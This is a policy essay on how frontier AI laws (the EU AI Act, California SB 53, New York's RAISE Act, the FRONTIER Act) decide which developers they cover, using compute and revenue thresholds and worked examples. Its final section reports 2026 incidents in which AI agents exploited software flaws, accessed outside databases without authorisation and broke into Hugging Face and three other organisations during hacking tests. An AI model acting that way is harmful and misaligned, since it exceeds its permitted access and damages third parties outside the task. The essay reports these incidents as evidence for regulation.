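# The assumption that frontier AI developers are few and identifiable

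## The assumption that frontier developers are few and identifiable

Frontier AI regulation is the branch of AI policy that deals with the most capable general-purpose AI models and the organisations that train them. Its rules apply to only a few developers. Either a legislature selects them by setting a threshold, such as an amount of computing power or revenue, or a regulator names the companies. Both approaches assume that the developers whose models matter most are few and that a government can identify them. If that assumption is wrong, a harmful model can still come from a developer outside the rules, even when every regulated company complies fully.

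### Basic terms

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, and a *frontier developer* is an organisation that trains one. The definition in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a UK government policy paper from February 2024, covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, so a model can drop out of the category within months even if it hasn't changed.

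Developers train a model by adjusting its *weights*, the numbers inside it that help determine its output for a given input. *Training compute* is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as one addition or multiplication). Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10^21 FLOP and its GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times as much. FLOP here is a total, while a data centre's speed is measured in operations per second. A data centre performing 10^20 operations per second would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26. Governments use training compute as a stand-in for capability because a developer can estimate it in advance, whereas, as Belfield points out, people often learn what a model can do only after training it or even after releasing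 it.

An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Its developer often cannot see how people use it, and Ball (2025) adds in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a malicious user can frequently remove its safeguards with very little compute. Duties on the developer therefore have most of their effect before release.

Laws use three devices to set which developers a rule covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes a *threshold* as a simple decision rule that compares a measurable quantity with a set value and gives heavier duties to whoever exceeds it. A threshold needs no case-by-case decision, but in practice it often leaves developers to measure themselves. *Designation* is a regulator's formal decision that a named company, service or model falls under a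 rule, and it requires a regulator who already knows where to look. A *registry* is an official record of developers, models or services, compiled from their filings. Entry in a registry may bring no duty beyond the filing, but the regulator learns from it who exists. Laws combine these devices; the EU's AI Act, for example, has a compute threshold and also lets the European Commission designate models. A rule's *regulated set* is the group of developers it covers at a given time.

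### Four claims inside the assumption

"Few and identifiable" packs together four claims about the world:

1. The developers are few.
2. Regulators can tell who they are.
3. The law can reach them.
4. The set changes slowly enough for the law to follow.

Policy papers from 2024 state that frontier developers are few. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) refers to "only a handful of companies", and Belfield to the five to ten biggest in the world. Belfield writes that, if trends continue, a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP will be possible by 2030, but it would take tens of millions of top-end chips, five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment, which no academic group, open-source group or start-up could raise. Nine months later, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that many small entities can develop hugely influential models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek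 as proof. I think both can be right, because Belfield counts the organisations able to carry out the largest training runs, while Bommasani and colleagues count those with influential models. A safety rule needs to cover the second group, which could include fifty organisations even if only five can carry out the largest runs.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, reads the AI Act as relying on a few leading companies that officials can track by name. On this reading, whenever OpenAI makes a new model, the Commission can decide that the Act covers it. A developer that nobody is tracking has to come forward. Bommasani and colleagues warn that where companies alone decide whether they are in scope, the result may be widespread "null compliance", as earlier AI policy in New York showed. This means that companies stay silent, and outsiders cannot tell whether they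 are breaking the law or the law does not apply to them.

A government may also know who built a model but have no power over them, because the developer is a foreign company with no local business or an arm of another state. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early paper on the subject, describes a version of this problem that begins with a company the government can regulate. Once a developer deploys a model with dangerous capabilities, those capabilities can soon reach "unregulable actors like criminals and adversary governments". The paper calls this the Proliferation Problem.

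Ball estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by around 400% a year and expects an expensive capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly twelve months. If this rule of thumb is close to right, a threshold that takes two years to amend will be off by a factor of a hundred by then. Training methods can also change. Ball notes that many thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which were plainly at the frontier but gained much of their ability from further training after the main run.

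The claims should be considered separately because they need different remedies if they fail. If there were forty developers, all domestic and registered, the claim that developers are few would be false but the others would largely hold, and a bigger budget for the regulator might be enough. A bigger budget would not help if there were only five developers but one was a foreign state laboratory.

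### Two ways to draw the set wrongly

Suppose there are ten developers, and a regulator has 24 staff to supervise those the law covers. A developer "matters" if its best model is close enough to the frontier for the regulator to want it covered.

| Developer | Training compute of largest model (FLOP) | Employees | Matters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 × 10^26 | 100,000 | yes |
| B | 3 × 10^26 | 2,000 | yes |
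| C | 2 × 10^26 | 60,000 | yes |
| D | 8 × 10^25 | 1,500 | yes |
| E | 6 × 10^25 | 80,000 | no |
| F | 4 × 10^25 | 200 | yes |
| G | 3 × 10^25 | 40,000 | no |
| H | 2 × 10^25 | 900 | no |
| I | 5 × 10^24 | 30,000 | no |
| J | 2 × 10^24 | 50 | no |

With the threshold at 10^26, the regulated set is A, B and C, and each gets eight supervisors. D and F also matter but fall outside the set, which is the error of omission. F, for example, trained its model on the outputs of A's model, a shortcut known as *distillation*. The *coverage ratio*, the share of developers near the frontier that are in the set, is three out of five.

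The regulator could lower the threshold to 10^25, which would cover all five developers that matter, as well as E, G and H, which don't matter. Its 24 staff would then be diluted across eight developers, three for each, and H, with 900 employees, would have to comply with rules that lawmakers wrote for much larger companies. The same eight would be covered without any change in the law if the threshold stayed at 10^26 and every developer trained with ten times as much compute. Ball objects to fixed thresholds because they eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply.

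A threshold can make both errors at once. If the threshold were instead 10,000 employees, the set would be A, C, E, G and I, which leaves out three of the five developers that matter and includes three that do not. Bommasani and colleagues caution against customary measures of company size because Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may be small by head count, while a head-count rule can include huge firms from other industries that are only trying out AI.

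Omission seems to me harder to notice than dilution, because a regulator stretched across too many developers sees its backlog grow, while the regulator of A, B and C sees only three compliant companies. How much dilution a rule can bear depends on what it requires. A one-page filing from each of eight developers burdens nobody. A *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe, is slow to write and check, so *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists "few covered developers" among the conditions for requiring one. The paper considers this condition likely to hold because frontier development takes so much compute, energy, capital and expertise.

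### Where the assumption came from

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary safety commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). In the official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the promises about particular models covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 among the examples of that frontier. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that this exempted any new model no better than GPT-4. A company behind the leaders could therefore sign without these promises applying to its next release. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), issued for a second round in September, closed that gap by comparing each new model with the signing company's own best.

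The list grew to sixteen companies. Wang, Huang and colleagues later scored all sixteen on their public conduct and found an average of 54%, with OpenAI highest at 83.3%, so even a small group of named companies that had volunteered did not do everything they had promised.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, replaced the invitation with a duty to report. The order (Federal Register, 2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" by capability, as one that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. It left the Secretary of Commerce to turn this definition into technical conditions and update them. Until then, the thresholds were 10^26 operations, about five times Belfield's figure for GPT-4, and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence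 data. Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights and the results of their safety tests. Owners of computing clusters with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second had to report those too, which gave officials some chance of noticing a developer who had not reported. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order's nearest successor is voluntary and left agencies to define its key term, "covered frontier model".

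The list became international at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), names all seven of the original White House companies and newcomers such as Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

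Bommasani and colleagues name eight developers behind noteworthy frontier models of March 2025: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI. Four of them were on the July 2023 list of seven, and five were among the sixteen companies that signed on the day in Seoul. The three missing from both lists, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, are Chinese. The other eleven Seoul signatories have no model among those of the eight developers. The comparison is rough because the eight are examples rather than a complete list, but it shows that the Seoul list both left out frontier developers and included companies that were not at the frontier.

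### Why governments liked a short list

The assumption was attractive mostly for practical reasons. Ball, who favours a focus on the frontier, argues that a small number of firms lets the state understand the field without a large and sudden increase in its powers. Officials also get a preview of capabilities that many more people will soon have. Belfield adds that only a few companies can carry out a frontier training run, and only once or twice a year, so the workload is small and compliance costs a small fraction of what the companies already spend. The hardware is easy to spot and comes from very few suppliers. He notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three companies, while each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has six to 59 manufacturers. *From Principles to Rules* adds that a handful of frontier developers can cope with loosely worded rules,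 which regulators with little expertise of their own may have to start with.

Informal pressure is also easier to apply to a few companies. Before its 2023 summit, the UK government wrote to seven of them asking for their safety policies, and all seven published them. In the same policy paper, the government concedes that voluntary arrangements will be "much harder" to govern if more firms build highly capable systems. Belfield likewise acknowledges that his own proposals would be much less effective if more compute stopped yielding better models, if developers struggled to concentrate enough electricity in one place, if algorithms improved significantly, or if it became practical to spread a training run across many sites.

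## Who counts as a frontier developer under current law

The White House's July 2023 list named companies, but the laws that followed in the EU, California, New York and Illinois use definitions instead. Companies are mostly responsible for working out whether they meet them. The definitions look similar because they rely heavily on training compute, but a developer can have the full set of duties in one jurisdiction and only a lighter set in another.

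### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates models through duties on the *provider*, meaning whoever develops a model and places it on the market under their own name. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model has "systemic risk", the provider must also notify the Commission, assess and mitigate the risks, and report incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

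The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider counts the FLOP itself and, under Article 52, has two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model passes the threshold or when it becomes known that the model will do so. Suppose a developer plans to train a model on a cluster running at 2 × 10^19 operations per second for 10^7 seconds, a little under four months. The run will total 2 × 10^26 FLOP and pass 10^25 on its sixth day. The developer could calculate this when it approved the plan, so the two weeks may start before training does.

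When it notifies the Commission, a provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the category. This procedure matters more as models grow, because the compute threshold stays fixed while the frontier advances. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) ties systemic risk to the most advanced models at any given time, or to others with an equivalent impact. Belfield estimates that GPT-4 used twice the threshold amount of compute. That much compute would no longer be enough to put a new model near the frontier, but its provider would still have to notify the Commission and argue for an exception.

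The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act contains the criteria. A recital that the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* gives examples:

- the quality or size of the training data
- the number of business users and end users
- the kinds of input and output
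- the model's autonomy and scalability
- the tools it can use

The European Commission has written that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents, though it describes its thinking as preliminary. So a distilled model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could come under the heavier duties if it were capable enough or had enough users. Once a model is designated, its provider must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

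Under Article 52, if the Commission "becomes aware" of a systemic-risk model that its provider hasn't reported, it may designate that model too. The article doesn't specify how the Commission would become aware of such a model.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, a duty repeated on the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The Commission does not appear to have published one by November 2026, fifteen months after the duties began to apply. Even a published list might have gaps, because the article protects trade secrets and confidential business information, and a provider might claim that protection for a model it hasn't announced.

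### California's SB 53

California's law regulating developers has been in force since January 2026. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* sets out the definitions, which a company can apply in three steps.

1. Is the model a *foundation model*, that is, trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks?
2. Did its training use more than 10^26 operations? If so, whoever trained it is a "frontier developer". A company that has begun such a run and intends to go past the line counts already.
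3. Did the developer and its affiliates together have gross revenues above $500 million? If so, it is a "large frontier developer".

The compute counted in the second step includes compute used for later modifications. A main run of 9 × 10^25 operations followed by 2 × 10^25 of further training totals 1.1 × 10^26, which exceeds the threshold. Counting this compute partly answers Ball's objection that thresholds miss reasoning models, although a model that gets its abilities from a small amount of further training can still stay below the threshold.

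Frontier developers with enough revenue to count as large have more duties. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it deploys a model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers. A large developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing *catastrophic risk*, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Every three months, it must also send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

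SB 53 has no register of developers, which leaves room for the "null compliance" that Bommasani and colleagues warned about. If a company has published nothing, outsiders may not be able to tell whether it is breaking the law or falls outside it because its largest training run stopped at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, below the 10^26 threshold.

### New York's RAISE Act and the distillation clause

New York's legislature passed a different test in June 2025. As Gluck describes it, a model counted as a frontier model if it used more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or if it was distilled from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. An earlier draft on the New York State Senate website had no $5 million minimum, so any model distilled from a frontier model would also have counted as one, however little the compute cost.

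Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In her memorandum, she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amending bill, S 8828, on 27 March 2026 (MLex, *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law*, 2026).

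The amendments dropped the distillation clause. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the text of S 8828, repeals the entire original article and replaces it with one that defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations and does not mention distillation. Some commentary predates this text. For example, National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), which describes the deal between the governor and the legislature, appeared on 2 January, six days before the bill was introduced.

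A distilled model counts as a frontier model in New York only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations. The definition counts compute from the original training run and any later modifications by the developer, but it has no provision for adding the compute used to train the model that supplied the outputs. Developer F, the invented company that trained on A's outputs with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, therefore falls outside the definition.

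But F might well have been outside the original act too. Gluck notes that the act's duties fell only on "large developers", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A company that distilled a single model for $6 million would have owned a frontier model without being a large developer. In practice, the clause mostly brought in additional models from companies that the act already covered, such as cheap versions of their flagships, along with followers rich enough to spend as much as the leaders. Its repeal probably removed few developers from the act's coverage.

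Another change in the same bill may matter more. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that the bill replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with a revenue test, which narrowed the group with the heaviest duties. The bill also created a lighter tier for every other frontier developer and dropped the $100 million condition on the cost of a model. The original act did not cover a company that trained a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations for $90 million, but the lighter tier does.

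### The New York register

New York's final act follows California's two tiers. Under both laws, every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, which New York requires within 72 hours. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and submit summaries of their internal-use risk assessments. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the preceding calendar year, so a laboratory with $20 million in sales qualifies if a conglomerate with enough revenue owns it.

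New York adds a registration requirement. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names and addresses, three contacts and its owners, meaning anyone with 5% or more of a privately held company or 50% or more of a listed one. The company must renew it every two years. Registered companies also pay pro rata shares of the supervising office's costs, and the office must publish a list of companies that have filed.

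The state opened the portal for these filings on 10 November 2026, and companies have until 1 January 2027 to register, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports. The act takes effect on the same day. The supervising office, DIGIT, is part of the Department of Financial Services. Its first full-time employee arrived in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). The state's Attorney General announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes.

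The register depends on companies classifying themselves correctly, a decision that starts in their legal departments. The same National Law Review guide recommends that each developer write a "coverage memorandum" recording its computing assumptions, affiliate revenue, New York connections and any exceptions. A state spokesperson gave no details on how officials would pursue a company that fails to register, according to The Paypers. The act allows DIGIT to charge $1,000 for each day without a filing. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than a tenth of one per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. If a company fails to publish or submit required documents, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

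Those larger penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports and disclose incidents, but S 8828 sets no specific penalty for them if they fail to do so.

The act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI models, and the Empire AI consortium, a research body defined in state law.

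### Illinois, Congress and the White House

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers describes the law's requirements as similar to California's and says it adds independent compliance audits.

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would replace all three state regimes with a federal one. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four co-sponsors on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action since its referral to two committees that day. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would define a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, as in the states, but its higher tiers would depend on spending as well as revenue. A *large* frontier developer would have had more than $50 million in gross revenues over the preceding 36 months and at least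 $1 billion in AI-related development spending. For a *very large* frontier developer, the thresholds would be $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

Under the bill, all frontier developers would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Large ones would also have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for an annual outside audit. Very large ones would also need a licensed independent organisation to assess continuously whether their precautions are adequate. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend any frontier developer's model on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of state law the bill would displace.

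Spending seems a better guide than revenue to how close a company is to the frontier, since a start-up can train a leading model years before it sells much. A developer with $60 million in revenue and $3 billion in spending over three years would count as large under the bill but small in New York. But the bill requires both conditions, so a laboratory with $3 billion in investors' money and no product would stay in the lowest tier. The bill's test can also be looser than New York's. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that has spent $400 million on AI development in three years would be large in New York but not under the bill.

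The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, has no threshold for which companies it covers. Like the commitments of 2023, it applies to companies that agreed to it. NDTV Profit, in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as the six companies that signed it with President Trump. The accord deals with internal controls and outside auditors, and nobody can enforce it in court.

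### The tests side by side

| Rule | What it regulates | Trigger | Who decides | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation under Annex XIII | The provider notifies; the Commission judges objections and can designate | Models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market |
| California SB 53 | Developers | More than 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | The developer | No exemption for universities |
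| RAISE as signed in December 2025 (since replaced) | Developers | More than $100 million in total compute spending on frontier models, including distilled models costing over $5 million | The developer | Academic research at accredited universities |
| RAISE as amended in March 2026 | Developers | More than 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | The developer; large ones register with DIGIT | Academic research at New York's accredited universities; Empire AI |
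| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers | More than 10^26 FLOP; two higher tiers by revenue and AI spending over 36 months | The developer; large ones register with the Commerce Department | No academic exemption in the definitions |
| White House Accord | Signatories | Signature | The company | Anyone who does not sign |

In the EU, a regulator can decide to place a particular model in the more heavily regulated category. In California and New York, the rules do not cover a developer whose models all stay below 10^26 FLOP, however capable those models are. DIGIT can write implementing regulations, but it cannot use them to designate individual companies as covered.

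### One developer under each test

K, another invented developer, has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, sells access to it in the EU, California and New York, and had revenue of $200 million last year. If each of its chips does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent, the training run took about 139 million chip-hours and cost about $280 million. That is more than K's revenue for the year, which is possible for a start-up with investors.

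In the EU, K has the full set of duties because its model was trained with twenty times the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and revenue is not part of the test. K should have notified the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the training run would pass the threshold.

In California, K is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish a transparency report and report incidents within 15 days, but it doesn't need a safety framework. New York puts K in the same tier and requires it to report incidents within 72 hours. K doesn't have to register there, so it won't be on DIGIT's public list. The main penalty clause doesn't apply if K publishes nothing. Under the original RAISE Act, K would have been a large developer with every duty in the law, because its compute bill was above $100 million. It is in the lighter tier because the law now uses revenue instead of compute cost.

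K's status under the FRONTIER Act would depend on its spending, since its revenue is well above the $50 million threshold. If salaries, experiments and earlier models brought its AI spending over three years to $1.2 billion, K would count as large and would have to register and hire an auditor. At $700 million it would stay in the lowest tier, but it would still face fines of up to $1 million per violation for each day a violation continues, because the penalty clause covers every frontier developer. The White House Accord would apply to K only if K signed it.

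New York uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so if K's revenue rose from $200 million in 2026 to $900 million in 2027, K would count as large only from January 2028. The FRONTIER Act would check the figures on the first day of every month and then give K 90 days to comply, once the bill's initial one-year grace period had passed.

### Who is covered so far

Official sources do little to identify frontier developers. The EU's list does not appear to exist yet, California keeps no register, and New York's first deadline is still to come. The White House Accord provides an official list of six signatories, but they signed voluntarily. Five of them are among the eight frontier developers that Bommasani and colleagues named in 2025, and the sixth is Nvidia, best known for making chips. The three of those eight that did not sign are again Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent.

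Infobae and The Paypers both name OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that must register in New York, but neither article gives a full list, so outsiders have to infer which other companies qualify. Companies the size of Google or Meta easily meet the revenue condition, so whether they are large frontier developers depends only on compute, which outsiders usually have to estimate. For a private start-up, outsiders may have to estimate the revenue as well.

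New York's list should provide the first official count of developers that meet a frontier law's own criteria, but it will include only large developers. If six companies file in January 2027, the list won't show how many others have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP with less than $500 million in revenue. DIGIT will learn of those developers only if they publish a report, disclose an incident or come to its attention some other way.

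## The case for regulating a few large companies

New York's register will list only large developers, and many people in AI policy consider that a strength. In *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (2024), the Institute for Law & AI called a separate legal category for the most advanced systems one of the few concrete proposals that industry and government had mostly agreed on. Supporters of a narrow category disagree about whether it should cover models or companies, but share most of their reasons for keeping it narrow.

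### The argument from concentration

The first reason is that the most compute-intensive models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to *Regulating the AI Frontier* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A rule aimed at those models therefore exempts smaller developers automatically. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts five to ten companies in the United States that build frontier systems.

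Supporters also expect new dangers to appear first in the most capable models, before anyone has prepared for them. Ball concludes that society should build safeguards for these models first, and he expects the leaders' safety practices to become a benchmark for other companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task of frontier regulation, at least for now, is to reduce uncertainty about how large the risks are. A regulator who studies the leaders can learn about a danger before it spreads. How useful this is depends on how far behind the other companies are. If they match a new capability in six months and the regulator needs four months to assess it, there are two months left to prepare.

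The regulator's capacity is also limited. Suppose the 24 supervisors from the earlier example each work 220 days a year. Together they could spend 528 working days a year on each of ten companies, but only about five on each of a thousand. Five days might be enough to read a company's safety framework, but hardly enough to check whether the company follows it. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that technical competence would be scarce even with unlimited funding. They add that exempting start-ups leaves those companies freer to experiment and reduces the pressure towards market concentration.

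Officials who closely supervise a few companies tend to defer to them, because the companies know more about the technology. Ball discusses this drawback at length. It is one route to *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Ball proposes that government authorise several private bodies, which would compete to certify developers who opt in. In return, developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that their users cause. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points to FINRA, the industry body that regulates American securities firms, as an example for Congress. Lawfare, a legal publication, describes a similar body for AI. Its rules would legally bind all frontier developers, and a government agency would supervise it to guard against capture.

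### Selecting models

State Senator Scott Wiener sponsored SB 53 and its predecessor SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Both bills use training compute to determine which models they cover. SB 53 adds the $500 million revenue test, so most of its requirements apply only to the largest companies, as Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*.

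Compute has practical advantages as a basis for regulation. CSET points out that, among models of the same type, compute correlates strongly with capability and is relatively easy to define, measure and verify. Caputo, describing an approach to AI development that he thought was ending, adds that officials could follow the chips and energy that large training runs need, and could roughly predict a model's capability from the size of its training run.

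SB 53 draws on the principles of the California Report, but Bommasani and colleagues endorsed no bill, and the law relies more on compute than they recommend. They describe four things a threshold can measure: the developer's size, the cost of building the model, the model's performance on tests, and its effects once people use it. They recommend choosing whichever best fits the rule's purpose. A rule against misuse, for example, might use tests of dangerous capabilities.

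A duty to take precautions during training has to apply before test results or user numbers are available, so those measures can't determine which developers it covers. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a threshold should never rest on compute alone, and that compute may work best as an easy first filter for finding developers to examine more closely.

### Selecting companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the regulatory threshold to the company. Their sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and the test could count only spending on compute. The rules could then apply to all of a covered company's frontier AI work, including how it protects its research secrets.

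After doing the work described here, members of both camps joined companies that these rules would cover. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists Ball as now at OpenAI and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the three co-leads of the California Report, as now at Anthropic.

Ball and Ramakrishnan write that perhaps the most common criticism of SB 1047's threshold was that it would cover more models as computing got cheaper. At the prices assumed earlier for the invented developer K, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. If the price of computing halved every two years, the same run would cost $17.5 million six years later, which many mid-sized companies could afford. Those companies would have to comply with rules meant for the leading developers, and the regulator would receive filings about models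 that were no longer near the frontier. JD Supra, a legal publisher, cites a projection that over 200 models will exceed the threshold by the start of 2030.

Raising the threshold would exempt those companies, but it would also miss more of the capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the more basic flaw is that training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. Better training methods make models below the threshold more capable. In the same month that SB 1047 was vetoed, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before it answers, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Such models also perform better when they have more computing power and time to work on a question, which a count of training compute leaves out.

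It also isn't always clear which computation to count. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for a training run, 1.5 × 10^25 repeating work after a crash, and 3 × 10^25 generating artificial training data with another model. The total is 8 × 10^25 if only the training run counts and 1.25 × 10^26 if everything does, and only the second figure exceeds California's threshold. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), SB 53 counts the original run and later "material modifications". That wording doesn't settle how to treat the artificial data. Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that states will answer such questions differently and that companies will choose whichever count exempts them from regulation.

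A threshold based directly on dangerous capabilities would avoid the arithmetic, but it would reward developers for not testing for them. A company that ran no tests for deception would have no result that brought it under the law.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, which American law often regulates as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. AI developers change their models constantly, and Ball notes that some update the weights almost weekly. Under a company-based rule, nobody would have to decide when an update amounts to a new model. The developer could regularly report any major new capabilities it had found, and report separately before a decision likely to increase capability substantially.

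### The reply from supporters of model thresholds

Supporters of model thresholds can answer the complaint that thresholds will burden small companies by pointing to SB 53's revenue test. A company that spends $17.5 million to cross 10^26 FLOP in 2032 will have only the law's lighter duties unless it also has the revenue of a large developer. The earlier SB 1047 instead limited its threshold to models whose training compute cost at least $100 million.

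Supporters of regulating a few large companies also expect lawmakers to update the thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues want governments to be able to change both the number and what it measures. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must report every year on whether the definitions need updating. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, points out that this is weaker than the EU's arrangement, under which the Commission can amend the thresholds itself. In California, the legislature would still have to act on the department's advice.

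The reply is a better answer to the charge of burdening small companies than to the charge of missing capable models. A revenue test can only remove companies from the group with the heaviest duties, so it would not catch a model like o1-mini if all of its developer's models stayed below the compute threshold. A company-based test would cover o1-mini, whatever its training compute, because OpenAI made it.

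But spending is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording depends on whether research has the "express or foreseeable aim" of matching typical human cognition across many domains. A company with $1.3 billion in AI spending could argue that it was under the limit because $400 million of that went to advertising models. Ball and Ramakrishnan respond that companies and their budgets change more slowly than models do, and that legislators without technical training can follow them more easily.

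The two camps disagree less about what the rules should require. Much of SB 53 already concerns company conduct, such as following a published safety framework and assessing the risks of internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that selecting developers by the size of their models and then regulating the whole company would be a sensible intermediate step.

### The incidents of 2026

Most of the dangers Ball and Ramakrishnan discussed were still predictions when they published their paper. *Trust but Verify* describes some of them as documented concerns, because models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases. The disclosed cases of models entering outside systems all came from large developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google), as the argument from concentration would predict.

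In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July).

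These two cases support Ball and Ramakrishnan's view of what the law should regulate. The harm came from how the companies ran tests, so a rule that took effect only when a developer released a model would have applied too late. A supervisor who inspected how the company isolated its test systems might have noticed the problem.

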